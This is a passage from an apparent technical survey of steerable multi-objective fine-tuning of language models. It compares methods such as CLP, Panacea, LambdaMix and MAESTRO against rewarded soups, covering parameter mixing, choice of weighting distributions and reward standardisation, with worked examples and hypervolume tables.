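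1. Draw a prompt, a weighting w and a KL strength β at random.
2. Combine the copies into one set of parameters for that w and β.
3. Generate a response with the resulting network.
4. Score the response on every objective, add up the scores in the proportions of w, and subtract β times the KL penalty.
5. Update the copies and the shared parameters, so that the response becomes more likely if it did better than expected and less likely if it did worse.

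The second step uses the formula

θ(w, β) = (1 − b)(w₁θ₁ + … + wₘθₘ) + b·θ_ref, with b = 1 − β_min/β

where β_min is the weakest penalty used in training. At β_min, b is 0 and the reference parameters drop out. At twice β_min, the network is halfway between the average of the copies and the reference model, and it approaches the reference model as β grows. (Wang and colleagues write the objective as 1 − α times the reward minus α times the KL divergence, which is equivalent if β = α/(1 − α).)

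The rule for b comes from the exact solution for a single reward. The best policy's log-probabilities differ from the reference model's by r/β, up to a constant, so doubling β halves the difference. This scaling is exact for logits but approximate for parameters. Wang and colleagues also tried setting b equal to α, which gave less control.

In the last step, each copy changes in proportion to its weight, so a copy with zero weight doesn't change. With a weighting of (0.8, 0.2), plain gradient ascent moves the first copy four times as far as the second, in the same direction. That direction comes from the scalarised reward, so the first copy also learns from the second objective.

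### Soups trained at every weighting

If the developer replicates all the parameters and fixes the KL strength at β_min, the formula becomes w₁θ₁ + … + wₘθₘ, the same as for rewarded soups, but the two methods train differently. If CLP drew only the weightings (1, 0) and (0, 1), each step would train one copy on one reward and leave the other copy unchanged, which amounts to training two separate specialists. Wang and colleagues therefore describe rewarded soups as a zero-shot version of CLP, because it never trains on the intermediate weightings.

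The earlier two-parameter example explaining Bone Soups also shows the effect of the extra weightings. Its specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1). Suppose joint training uses the weightings (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) equally often and adjusts both copies to maximise the average scalarised reward. The copies then settle at about (1, 0.58) and (3, −1.11). The table shows how far each method falls short of the best possible scalarised reward.

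| Weighting | Soup of specialists | Jointly trained copies |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.18 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.04 |

Joint training does slightly worse when one reward has all the weight, but it gains more than that at weightings in between. It can't fully remove the shortfall, because the combined parameters still lie on a straight line and the best parameters for the three weightings don't. With three rewards, Wang and colleagues also found that soups did better when one reward had all the weight, while the version of CLP that replicates every parameter did better in between.

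### How much of the network to replicate

Wang and colleagues tested three versions of CLP. The full version replicates every parameter, the attention version replicates only the attention layers, and the logit version replicates only the last layer. The last layer multiplies the network's final hidden state by a matrix to get the logits, so averaging these matrices is the same as averaging the logits they produce. The logit version is therefore a decoding mixture whose specialists share everything except the last layer, so it needs only one pass through the network.

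The logit version has the best theoretical support, but it gave the least control. Wang and colleagues trained T5 models to summarise news stories using pairs of conflicting rewards. The rewards were drawn from three scores: whether the article supported the summary, word overlap with a reference summary, and a learned quality score. The full and attention versions produced wide, evenly spaced fronts, while the logit version's results bunched together. With a three-billion-parameter model and Reddit posts, its results collapsed into a small region. The hidden state for a given text is the same whatever the weighting, so any difference in behaviour must come from the last layer. Wang and colleagues suspect that this layer is too small a part of the network to represent the different behaviours.

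The attention version did nearly as well as the full version while replicating a much smaller part of the network. Both responded to the weighting after 10,000 of 90,000 training steps, but the logit version and a model given the weighting in its prompt took much longer. Adding the weighting to the full version's prompt helped slightly with one pair of rewards and made little difference with another.

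One news story was about the disc jockey Dave Cash's 50 years on air. With most of the weight on support from the article, the full version wrote that "a radio DJ" had marked the anniversary of his first broadcast. With most of the weight on word overlap, it named him as Kenny Cash and placed his first show on Radio London. Both details are wrong, since according to the article he began in Canada, and the only Kenny in it is another broadcaster. The weighting worked as intended, because a vaguer summary is easier to support. The logit version wrote the same sentence at all three weightings tested.

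CLP uses the weighting itself as the averaging coefficients, but a developer can also train a network to choose them. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, where the user chooses a risk level instead of a reward weighting. The risk level is the fraction of worst responses that the objective counts. At a level of 0.1, the model is trained to maximise the average score of the worst tenth of its responses to each prompt. The objective changes non-linearly with the level, especially at low levels, so a small trained network converts the level into coefficients for combining sets of parameter changes. Liu and colleagues found that this gave more reliable control than stating the level in the prompt. Their main experiments used a model with only 70 million parameters, though they also tested models with 2.8 billion and 8 billion.

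### Panacea: the weighting as singular values

Panacea makes a much smaller part of the network depend on the weighting. Zhong and colleagues write each low-rank adapter as a sum of rank-one matrices, each the product of one column vector and one row vector, multiplied by a strength called a singular value. For a weighting w, an adapted matrix is

W = W₀ + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ + s(w₁p₁q₁ᵀ + … + wₘpₘqₘᵀ)

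The first k terms are the same for every weighting, so they can capture what the objectives have in common. Each of the other m terms belongs to one objective, and its strength is that objective's weight times a scale s. Zhong and colleagues set k to 8 throughout, so with two objectives each adapter has ten terms, two of which depend on the weighting. If s is 0.01 and the weighting is (0.8, 0.2), those two have strengths of 0.008 and 0.002. A penalty during training keeps the vectors roughly at right angles to one another, as in a true singular value decomposition.

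Without the scale s, a weight of 0.8 would swamp the learned strengths of the shared terms, which mostly lie between 0.01 and 0.00001. These strengths also vary between matrices, so each matrix has its own learned s. In an ablation on helpfulness and harmlessness, Zhong and colleagues replaced the learned scales with fixed ones ranging from 1 to 0.00001, and every fixed scale gave a much worse front.

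They also found that adapting only the attention layers, only the feed-forward layers or only the first ten layers worked about as well as adapting the whole network, but adapting only the last ten layers worked less well. Together with the poor results of CLP's logit version, this suggests that the weighting has to enter the network early enough for later layers to use it.

Panacea's training is similar to CLP's but keeps the KL strength fixed. At each step, Panacea draws a weighting, inserts it into every adapter, computes the objective for that weighting and updates the vectors, the shared strengths and the scales. The method works with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning. In a reinforcement learning run on helpfulness and harmlessness, the model first improved quickly on harmlessness, then became helpful, and only later covered the whole Pareto front.

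Wang and colleagues point out that Panacea can be seen as a case of CLP. It gives each objective its own rank-one term instead of its own copy of whole layers. Moving from (1, 0) to (0, 1) therefore changes each matrix by s(p₂q₂ᵀ − p₁q₁ᵀ), which has rank at most two. Zhong and colleagues argue that so small a change can be enough, reporting that a rank-four adapter did about as well as full fine-tuning on Alpaca-7B. But that adapter had all four terms for one task, while Panacea gives each objective only one. In Lin and colleagues' ablation of PARM, replacing Panacea's adapter with a richer one improved both hypervolume and average scalarised return, which suggests that the small number of terms can limit performance.

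Zhong and colleagues also prove that Panacea recovers the whole Pareto front, assuming it can reach the highest possible value of the objective for every weighting. If one set of trained parameters can do this for all weightings at once, the average objective reaches its maximum only when the model is optimal for almost every weighting. Most of the difficulty is in meeting this assumption, which fails in the two-parameter example because no straight line passes through all the best points. Panacea also moves each matrix along a straight line as the weighting changes, so the theorem doesn't establish how close a real model comes to the front.

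### LambdaMix: one adapter per objective

Karouzos and Aletras give each objective a whole adapter in their method, LambdaMix. They took this design from Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret (2025), in *Pareto Low-Rank Adapters*, who used it for supervised tasks such as segmenting images and estimating depth in them. Dimitriadis and colleagues also train the base network, so that it learns features useful for every task, while LambdaMix keeps the base network frozen. For two objectives, each adapted matrix is

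W(λ) = W₀ + (α/r)(λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂)

Here λ is the weighting, r is the adapters' rank and α is a constant (not CLP's α). In the experiments r was 8 and α was 128, so the adapters' contribution was multiplied by 16. The formula averages the products BA, which avoids the cross terms that come from averaging B and A separately. B starts at zero, so the initial model is identical to the base model at every weighting. LambdaMix has no shared trainable part, so each adapter has to learn anything the two objectives have in common.

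LambdaMix uses the weighting twice in each update, first to set the mixture of adapters that generates the responses, and then to set how much each reward counts. In the experiments, the mixed model generated eight responses to each prompt. LambdaMix standardises each reward within that group by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation, and then applies the weighting.

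This example uses a group of only three responses, with weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. The last column shows how the same responses would score with the weights reversed.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Standardised | Combined at (0.8, 0.2) | Combined at (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.8 | −1 and 0 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Second | 4 | 1.0 | 0 and 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
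| Third | 6 | 0.6 | 1 and −1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

The third response ranks first when helpfulness has the larger weight, and the second ranks first when harmlessness does. Without standardisation, the third response would rank first under both weightings, because its raw score at (0.2, 0.8) is 1.68 against 1.60 for the second. Helpfulness would determine the top response even with only 20 per cent of the weight, because its scores vary over a range ten times as wide as those for harmlessness.

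LambdaMix then standardises the combined scores across the batch. If the batch contained only these three responses, the scores at (0.8, 0.2) would become −1.11, 0.28 and 0.83. GRPO uses these numbers to make the third response more likely, the second slightly more likely and the first less likely. A KL penalty limits how far the model moves from the base model.

To see what happens to the adapters, shrink a matrix to a single number. Let α/r, A₁ and A₂ all be 1, and let B₁ and B₂ start at 0. Suppose that the gradient for the combined number is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1. Plain gradient ascent then raises B₁ by 0.1 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.16 and B₂ by 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.04. At (0.8, 0.2), the combined number rises by 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.136. At (0.2, 0.8), it rises by only 0.064. An update for one weighting therefore also changes the model at other weightings, but less so when they are very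 different. (Karouzos and Aletras used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's steps, so the real proportions differ.)

### Varying the mixture and the rewards together

Karouzos and Aletras tested whether the weighting needs to set both the mixture of adapters and the reward weights. Using Qwen3.5-9B, they trained one version that varied the mixture but always weighted the rewards equally. Another varied the reward weights but always generated responses with an equal mixture. A third kept both fixed. They gave all versions the same architecture, initial parameters, data and training budget, and tested each at the same eleven mixtures.

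| What varied in training | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture and reward weights together | 0.8735 | 1.931 | 1.982 |
| Mixture only | 0.8144 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Reward weights only | 0.7960 | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Neither | 0.8203 | 0.117 | 0.169 |

Varying only one gave no more coverage than varying neither, and almost no more control. Varying both widened the helpfulness span about fourteenfold compared with the best of the other versions. Therefore, neither having one adapter per objective nor training on many different reward weightings is enough to make a model steerable.

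The averages of the updates help to explain this. At the start of training, let g₁ and g₂ be the changes to the network that would most improve each objective. If the mixture is λ and the reward weighting is v, an update pushes the first adapter in proportion to

λ₁(v₁g₁ + v₂g₂)

When λ and v are the same and λ₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, the average gradient is g₁/3 + g₂/6 for the first adapter and g₁/6 + g₂/3 for the second. Each adapter therefore learns its own objective twice as strongly as the other objective. If either λ or v is fixed at (0.5, 0.5), the average gradient is g₁/4 + g₂/4 for both adapters, so they learn much the same thing and changing the mixture later has little effect.

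Karouzos and Aletras leave to future work whether the mixture and the reward weights have to match exactly. The calculation suggests that they only need to rise and fall together, but it covers only early training with plain gradient steps.

Varying both the mixture and the reward weights also gave the highest hypervolume on the other two tasks, where Karouzos and Aletras left out the version that varied neither. One task combined mathematics problems with instructions about the form of the answer. The number of correct answers out of 300 varied by about 86 when both settings varied, by 15 when only the mixture did, and by 5 when only the reward weights did. The other task was to rewrite online comments to reveal less about the writer while keeping their wording. The number of comments out of 111 that passed the privacy check varied by eight when both settings varied, and by one or two when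 only one did. This is weaker evidence, because a difference of a few comments could easily be due to chance.

The ablation covers one base model, and all of LambdaMix's experiments have two objectives. The same calculation suggests that training would be harder with more. If training draws weightings of m objectives uniformly, an adapter's own objective accounts for 2/(m + 1) of its average update. That share is two thirds for two objectives, half for three and 18 per cent for ten, so the adapters would become distinct more slowly as objectives are added. However, Wang and colleagues trained CLP with three rewards, and Zhong and colleagues trained Panacea with up to ten objectives, though they used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning for more than three.

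### When standardising the rewards helps

Standardising each reward within its group prevented helpfulness from dominating in the three-response example. Karouzos and Aletras also trained LambdaMix without this step but kept the standardisation across the batch. The table lists the hypervolume with and then without the step. They ran the rewriting task only on the two largest models.

| Base model | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Mathematics and instructions | Rewriting comments |
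|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.763, 0.703 | 0.529, 0.514 | |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.791, 0.768 | 0.656, 0.737 | |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.874, 0.848 | 0.810, 0.759 | 0.386, 0.438 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.855, 0.827 | 0.890, 0.898 | 0.446, 0.455 |

Standardisation improved coverage for all four models on helpfulness and harmlessness, where learned models produce rewards with no fixed range. On mathematics it helped two models and hurt two, and on rewriting it hurt both models. The scores on those tasks already lie between 0 and 1, so there was less to correct.

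Karouzos and Aletras suggest that standardisation can also create an imbalance, because it magnifies differences on an objective whose scores barely vary within a group. Suppose four of eight responses solve a mathematics problem, and seven of the eight follow both instructions while the other follows only one. In the raw scores, a wrong answer loses 1 point and the missed instruction loses 0.5. After standardisation, the wrong answer loses 1.87 and the missed instruction loses 2.83. With equal weights, the model would then learn more from the missed instruction than from the wrong answer.

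Control can be steadier even when coverage is lower. On the rewriting task with Qwen3.6-27B, standardisation removed all three reversals on the privacy objective, but five of the eleven weightings then gave identical scores. Without standardisation, all eleven gave different scores.

Wang and colleagues dealt with the problem of scale differently in CLP. They chose a typical range for each reward in advance and mapped it to the interval from 0 to 1, using the same mapping for every prompt. Training still maximises a fixed weighted sum minus the KL penalty, and a reward that barely varies on one prompt doesn't gain influence on that prompt. However, the developer has to know the ranges before training.

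## Choosing which weightings to train on

A conditioned policy learns from the weightings used in training, so the developer has to choose how often each one appears. The model gets little training on extreme weightings if nearly all of them are close to equal, and little on compromises if nearly all are extreme. A poor choice can collapse the Pareto front.

The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number αᵢ per objective, called a concentration. (It is unrelated to the α in LambdaMix's adapters.) The probability density of a weighting w is proportional to

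w₁^(α₁ − 1) · … · wₘ^(αₘ − 1)

If every concentration is 1, all the exponents are 0, so all weightings are equally likely. Concentrations below 1 put more draws near the corners, where one objective has almost all the weight, and concentrations above 1 put more near the centre. The table shows the effect for two objectives with the same concentration.

| Concentration | One weight above 0.9 | Both weights between 0.4 and 0.6 |
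|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% of draws | 9% of draws |
| 0.5 | 41% | 13% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 16% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 47% |

Extreme weightings also become rarer as objectives are added. With every concentration at 1, some objective has a weight above 0.9 in 20 per cent of draws for two objectives, 3 per cent for three and 0.4 per cent for four.

### No fixed distribution suits every pair

Gupta and colleagues varied the concentration for MO-ODPO, their prompt-conditioned method. On assistant conversations, low concentrations produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On Reddit summaries, high concentrations bunched the results around a single point. The best setting was 1.0 for the conversations and 0.7 for the summaries.

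Two small examples show how each problem could arise. Suppose a model can reach average scores of (1, 5), (4, 4) or (5, 1). The compromise, (4, 4), is best whenever the first weight is between 0.25 and 0.75, which covers 90 per cent of draws at a concentration of 5 but only a third at 0.5. Sampling near the corners therefore gives the model less training on the compromise. Now suppose one response scores (0.6, 0.4) and another (0.2, 0.5). The second is better only if the first weight is below 0.2, which happens in 30 per cent of draws at a concentration of 0.5 and 2 per cent at 5. If sampling stayed near the centre, the first response would almost always be better, so the model would get little training in when to give the second. The weighting at which the best response changes depends on the objectives, and the developer rarely knows it in advance.

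Wang and colleagues compared concentrations of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 on Reddit summaries. They call 0.3 the narrowest setting, although its draws lie mostly at the two ends. Lower concentrations gave more control, sometimes with a slightly worse front. This fits CLP's design, which keeps a separate copy of some parameters for each objective. By the same calculation as for LambdaMix's adapters, a copy's own objective accounts for 81 per cent of its average early update at a concentration of 0.3, 67 per cent at 1 and 55 per cent at 5. As the concentration approaches zero, CLP becomes rewarded soups.

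Lee and colleagues found that a concentration of 5 worked for harmlessness and helpfulness but collapsed the Pareto front for humour and helpfulness. Lowering the concentration to 0.5 restored the front.

Across the three papers, the best concentration seems to depend more on the objectives than on the method. For summaries, lower concentrations gave more control with both CLP and MO-ODPO. For helpfulness and harmlessness, higher ones worked better with both MO-ODPO and the prompted policy that Lee and colleagues trained with PPO. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers only a few pairs of objectives, and the CLP and MO-ODPO teams shared several members. A developer with a new pair would still have to try several concentrations.

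### Extra corners and widening schedules

Some methods don't sample weightings from a plain Dirichlet distribution. According to Lee and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues' Panacea samples uniformly but gives extra probability to the corners, where one reward has all the weight. Uniform sampling alone almost never picks a corner exactly, but evaluations usually include the corners.

LambdaMix has a schedule that starts at equal weights and widens. Karouzos and Aletras cycle through four base weightings: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and one random draw that stays fixed. At update s of 500, they turn the base weighting a into a training weighting λ with

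λᵢ ∝ (aᵢ + 10⁻⁸)^(s/150)

At the first update the exponent is 0, so every training weighting is (0.5, 0.5). At update 150 the exponent is 1, so the training weightings equal the base weightings. After that they become more extreme. For example, a base weighting of (0.7, 0.3) ends up at about (0.94, 0.06).

The corners widen much faster than this suggests. By update 15, the base weighting (1, 0) gives (0.86, 0.14), and by update 40 it gives (0.99, 0.01). So for more than nine tenths of training, half the updates put at least 99 per cent of the weight on one objective. This probably contributes to LambdaMix's wide spans, because nearly all the gradient in those updates goes to one adapter.

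The schedule comes from Dimitriadis and colleagues, who compared it with random Dirichlet draws on supervised tasks. They tested each method with and without a gradual shift towards the corners, and found that the fixed schedules produced fronts whose models differed more in behaviour. Karouzos and Aletras don't report a similar comparison for language models trained by reinforcement learning.

### Letting the distribution follow the model

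MAESTRO, which Lee and colleagues introduced in October 2026, changes the distribution of weightings during training. The weighting is given in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and the model is trained with PPO on the scalarised reward. MAESTRO adds an adversary, a second update rule that shifts the Dirichlet distribution towards the weightings with the lowest scores.

Write J_w(π) for the average scalarised reward when the prompt states the weighting w. Ordinary training maximises the average of J_w over a fixed distribution, while MAESTRO aims for

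max over π, min over α, of E[ J_w(π) ], with w drawn from Dirichlet(α)

Lee and colleagues give a simple argument for the change. Suppose 10 per cent of sampled weightings are hard to serve. One model scores 4 on the easy weightings and 2 on the hard ones, and another scores 5 and 1. The second model ranks higher under ordinary training because its average is higher, 4.6 against 3.8. The first ranks higher under the minimax objective because its worst score is higher. The argument assumes that no available model scores 5 on the easy weightings and 2 on the hard ones.

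Training on the single worst weighting would neglect all the others, and the target would jump whenever a different weighting became the worst. A Dirichlet distribution keeps some spread around the target. MAESTRO starts with every concentration at 1 and repeats four steps:

1. Draw eight prompts, each with a weighting from the current distribution, and have the model respond.
2. Score the responses and estimate how the average score would change if each concentration rose. Call this estimate gᵢ for objective i.
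3. Multiply each concentration by exp(−ηgᵢ), keeping it between 0.001 and 100.
4. Draw 64 prompts with weightings from the new distribution, and update the model with PPO.

The step size η was 0.1 for two objectives and 0.3 for three. The estimate in the second step is the batch average of

(R − R̄) · (log wᵢ − E[log wᵢ])

where R is a response's score, R̄ is the average score in the batch, and E[log wᵢ] is the expected value under the current distribution. The estimate is negative when responses with an unusually large weight on objective i score below average. The third step then raises that concentration, so that such weightings come up more often. Multiplying also keeps the concentrations positive, as a Dirichlet distribution requires.

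For example, a batch might contain only two responses, with both concentrations at 1, so that E[log wᵢ] is −1. The response at weighting (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.3 and the one at (0.2, 0.8) scores 0.7. This gives g₁ = −0.139 and g₂ = 0.139, so the concentrations become 1.014 and 0.986. The next draws will lean very slightly towards the first objective, where the model scored lower. If the scores were low near the centre and high near both corners, both concentrations would rise and the draws would move towards the centre.

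### Why the adversary uses ranks

The scores in the second step are not the raw scalarised rewards. Suppose the helpfulness rewards average 2 and the harmlessness rewards average −1. Any weighting that favours harmlessness would then have a low scalarised reward, however well the model performed under it, so the adversary would keep moving towards harmlessness. Rewards with a larger range would also dominate each step.

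MAESTRO therefore compares each response's reward r with the rewards r′ of the other seven responses, one objective at a time:

r̃ = average of σ(r − r′)

where σ is again the logistic function. A lead of 4 points over another response counts as 0.98, almost a full win, while a lead of 0.1 counts as 0.52. When the rewards are far apart, r̃ is close to the response's rank in the batch. When they are close together, it still depends on the size of the differences. MAESTRO adds up these values in the proportions of the weighting to get R. Only the adversary uses them, and PPO still trains the model on the raw rewards.

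The exact form of this score seems to matter little. Lee and colleagues got similar fronts when they rescaled each reward by its known range instead of using ranks, and when they made σ sharper or flatter. But with ranks, the developer doesn't have to know the ranges beforehand.

A low score is also an imperfect sign that a weighting needs more training. If a model already earns the best achievable rewards for each weighting, (1, 5), (4, 4) or (5, 1), its scalarised reward is 5 at the corners and 4 at equal weights. The adversary would then move towards the centre, even though the model has nothing left to learn there. Measuring how far each score falls short of the best achievable score would avoid this, but would require knowing that best score. Lee and colleagues found much higher returns at the corners than near the centre, and they say the adversary therefore concentrates on compromise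 weightings.

### The ablation against fixed distributions

To test the adversary, Lee and colleagues trained the same model on assistant conversations with fixed concentrations of 0.5, 1 and 5. For harmlessness and helpfulness, where 5 was the best fixed setting, MAESTRO covered about the same range but gave better trade-offs throughout. Its advantage was much larger for humour and helpfulness, where 5 was the worst. MAESTRO matched or beat every fixed setting on both pairs.

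This is good evidence that MAESTRO saves the developer from tuning the distribution, but weaker evidence that a moving distribution beats a well-chosen fixed one. The test included only three settings, all of which treated the two objectives alike, and Lee and colleagues compare the fronts here by eye, without giving hypervolumes.

The humour result is hard to explain if the adversary moves towards the centre, since fixed sampling near the centre did worst on that pair. The order of sampling may explain it. MAESTRO starts with even sampling, so the model may learn to respond to the weighting before the draws become concentrated. The paper doesn't report the concentrations during training, which would help to settle this.

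The adversary also can't create a trade-off between objectives that hardly conflict. Even training separately for each weighting produced little spread on one pair of objectives for summaries, faithfulness and the score from an alternative quality model, and MAESTRO's results on that pair collapsed to a single point.

Training on many weightings can strengthen the KL penalty relative to the rewards. A specialist receives its reward at full weight. In a conditioned model for two objectives, any behaviour that doesn't change with the weighting receives each reward at an average weight of a half, but the KL penalty still applies in full. Lee and colleagues show that dividing the penalty's coefficient, β, by the number of objectives restores the specialist's balance between reward and penalty for a model that ignores the weighting altogether. They report gains from this change, but those runs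 also allowed the model to drift further from the reference model, which may explain part of the improvement.

### What the guarantee assumes

Let V*(w) be the best scalarised reward the network could reach if trained for the weighting w alone. Lee and colleagues assume that a single set of parameters comes within ε of V*(w) at every weighting. They prove that this model is within ε of the best possible value of the minimax objective. It is also approximately Pareto-optimal among the policies the network can represent, wherever every objective has a positive weight. Panacea's theorem rests on the same assumption with ε = 0.

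The proof describes such a model but doesn't show that MAESTRO's training would find it. Lee and colleagues call the adversary's update a heuristic because it doesn't follow the exact gradient of the minimax objective. They also acknowledge that if ε were zero, the same model would be optimal under any fixed distribution. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer an adversary. The choice of distribution matters when one model can't perform well on every weighting, or hasn't trained long enough to, and the evidence for that case is the ablation.

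A good worst case also doesn't imply a responsive model. A model that always delivers (4, 4) has a scalarised reward of 4 at every weighting. The perfectly responsive model scores 5 at the corners, but its lowest score is also 4. More generally, when the achievable set is convex, the minimax theorem implies that some policy that ignores the weighting attains the best possible worst case. MAESTRO's training encourages the model to follow the weighting only because the sampled weightings stay spread out and PPO rewards each response according to the weighting in its prompt.

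Lee and colleagues suggest checking the assumption by comparing MAESTRO with separately trained models at each weighting. A large gap would show that ε is large. A small gap is less informative, because the separately trained models may also fall well short of V*(w).

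## Measured coverage of the Pareto front

In three studies, researchers trained conditioned policies and combinations of specialists with the same models and data, then measured how much of the Pareto front each covered. In each study, the researchers' own conditioned policy covered more of the front than rewarded soups on most tasks, but other conditioned policies often covered less.

| | CLP (2024) | MAESTRO (2026) | LambdaMix (2026) |
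|---|---|---|---|
| Models | T5, 60 million to 3 billion parameters | LLaMA-2-7B | Four models, 4 to 27 billion parameters |
| Tasks | Summaries | Assistant conversations, summaries | Assistant conversations, mathematics with instructions, rewriting comments |
| Where the weighting enters | Parameters | Prompt | Parameters |
| Combined specialists tested | Rewarded soups | Rewarded soups, Bone Soups | Soups, five other merging methods, HoE |
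| Other conditioned policies tested | Prompting | Panacea, RiC | Prompting, Panacea, MOC, PRISM |

### Compromises and extremes

The CLP study is now mainly of historical interest because its models are so small. In most of its experiments, Wang and colleagues trained a T5 model with 220 million parameters to summarise news articles. They trained every method for the same number of steps and scored each by its reward minus the KL penalty. A method therefore gained little if it raised its reward by drifting far from the reference model.

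With two rewards, most of the rewarded soups' front lay inside the fronts of three jointly trained policies: the full and attention versions of CLP, and a policy that read the weighting in its prompt. With three rewards and 13 weightings, soups did best where one reward had all the weight, and the full version of CLP did best in between, with the attention version close behind.

The MAESTRO results show the same pattern, although Lee and colleagues don't mention it. For each method, they report the average scalarised reward at the weighting it serves worst, and the gap between that reward and the reward at the weighting it serves best. Adding the two gives the best-served reward. The table shows the worst- and best-served rewards for BeaverTails prompts, averaged over five training runs with different random seeds.

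| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness: worst | Best | Humour and helpfulness: worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 0.76 | 1.92 | 1.08 | 2.19 |
| Bone Soups | 0.41 | 2.41 | 0.67 | 2.49 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.29 | 2.33 | 0.35 | 2.35 |
| Panacea | 0.32 | 1.56 | 0.20 | 1.54 |
| RiC | 0.02 | 2.19 | −0.05 | 2.26 |

MAESTRO's lowest score across the weightings is far higher than any other method's, but both kinds of soup have a higher top score. The soups probably reach their top scores at or near one end of the range of weightings, because Lee and colleagues found much higher returns at the ends than near the centre. A user who cares about only one objective may therefore be better off with a specialist.

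The gap between a method's best and worst scores across weightings has to be read alongside the scores. Panacea's gap is almost as small as MAESTRO's, but only because Panacea scores so low even on its best weighting. Lee and colleagues also warn that a policy that ignores the weighting can have a small gap.

### Conditioned policies that lost to soups

Hypervolume shows more clearly how the methods rank overall. The table shows its average and standard deviation over the same five runs.

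| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 ± 0.22 | 8.87 ± 0.28 | 1.48 ± 0.11 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 ± 0.11 | 6.98 ± 0.37 | 1.47 ± 0.03 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 ± 0.08 | 5.54 ± 0.14 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
| Panacea | 7.72 ± 0.32 | 4.46 ± 0.09 | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| RiC | 6.60 ± 0.22 | 4.55 ± 0.49 | 1.32 ± 0.04 |

On the two assistant tasks, MAESTRO's lead is several times larger than the variation between runs. But the other two conditioned methods, Panacea and RiC, did worse than ordinary rewarded soups. Conditioning a model on the weighting therefore isn't enough to beat a combination of specialists, and how the developer trains the conditioned model matters at least as much.

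Lee and colleagues describe MAESTRO's front for humour and helpfulness as comparable to that of Bone Soups, though its hypervolume is 27 per cent higher. They don't explain the difference. They also judge from plots of the fronts that MAESTRO matches or exceeds per-weighting training, which they leave out of the five-run averages.

On summaries, MAESTRO and Bone Soups are effectively tied in hypervolume. They differ by less than 0.01, while MAESTRO's hypervolume varies by 0.11 between runs. Bone Soups does better on the weighting each method serves worst, scoring −0.18 against MAESTRO's −0.28. Lee and colleagues attribute the narrow differences to the objectives, which conflict much less here than in the assistant tasks.

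Panacea has the lowest hypervolume on summaries but the highest average scalarised return, at 0.67 compared with 0.65 for Bone Soups and 0.60 for MAESTRO. Its return is about 2.5 at its best weighting and −0.6 at its worst. A few very high returns at one end of the range of weightings can raise the average without covering much of the front.

Karouzos and Aletras ran a broader comparison for LambdaMix. They trained rank-eight adapters on four models and tested them on up to three tasks. Besides the conditioned policies and merging methods, they trained separate models for five weightings, once with GRPO and once with GDPO. The table lists hypervolumes, and its last column gives the better of the GRPO and GDPO sets. The soups are linear interpolations of the two single-objective GDPO specialists.

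| Task and model | LambdaMix | Prompting | Panacea | Soups | HoE | Per-weighting training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness: Olmo 3 7B | 0.763 | 0.440 | 0.373 | 0.624 | 0.784 | 0.471 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.791 | 0.747 | 0.633 | 0.737 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.874 | 0.776 | 0.691 | 0.743 | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.855 | 0.796 | 0.707 | 0.748 | 0.766 | 0.752 |
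| Mathematics and instructions: Olmo 3 7B | 0.529 | 0.404 | 0.155 | 0.414 | 0.558 | 0.450 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.656 | 0.534 | 0.542 | 0.593 | 0.581 | 0.593 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.810 | 0.522 | 0.483 | 0.685 | 0.686 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.890 | 0.572 | 0.497 | 0.796 | 0.823 | 0.830 |
| Rewriting comments: Qwen3.5-9B | 0.386 | 0.332 | 0.395 | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.426 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.446 | 0.353 | 0.368 | 0.360 | 0.368 | 0.441 |

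LambdaMix has the highest hypervolume in seven of the ten rows. HoE, which routes between separately trained adapters, leads on both tasks with Olmo 3 7B. In the remaining row, rewriting with Qwen3.5-9B, soups, HoE, per-weighting training and even Panacea beat LambdaMix. LambdaMix would lead there without reward standardisation, but a developer would have to know in advance when to skip that step.

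Plain soups had a higher hypervolume than the conditioned baselines in 35 of 40 comparisons: seven of ten rows against the prompted policy, nine each against Panacea and PRISM, and all ten against MOC. The prompted policy beat soups on helpfulness and harmlessness with all three Qwen models, so the result depends on the task as well as the method.

### How far results move with the weighting

The next table shows the range of average scores on each task's two objectives, in the order named. Scores for helpfulness and harmlessness come from learned reward models. The other scores are fractions between 0 and 1.

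| Task and model | LambdaMix | Prompting | Soups | HoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness: Olmo 3 7B | 3.74, 4.94 | 0.43, 0.46 | 2.95, 3.84 | 6.11, 6.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79, 0.32 | 0.48, 0.15 | 0.55, 0.16 | 1.04, 0.27 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.93, 1.98 | 0.30, 0.38 | 0.51, 0.73 | 0.82, 0.74 |
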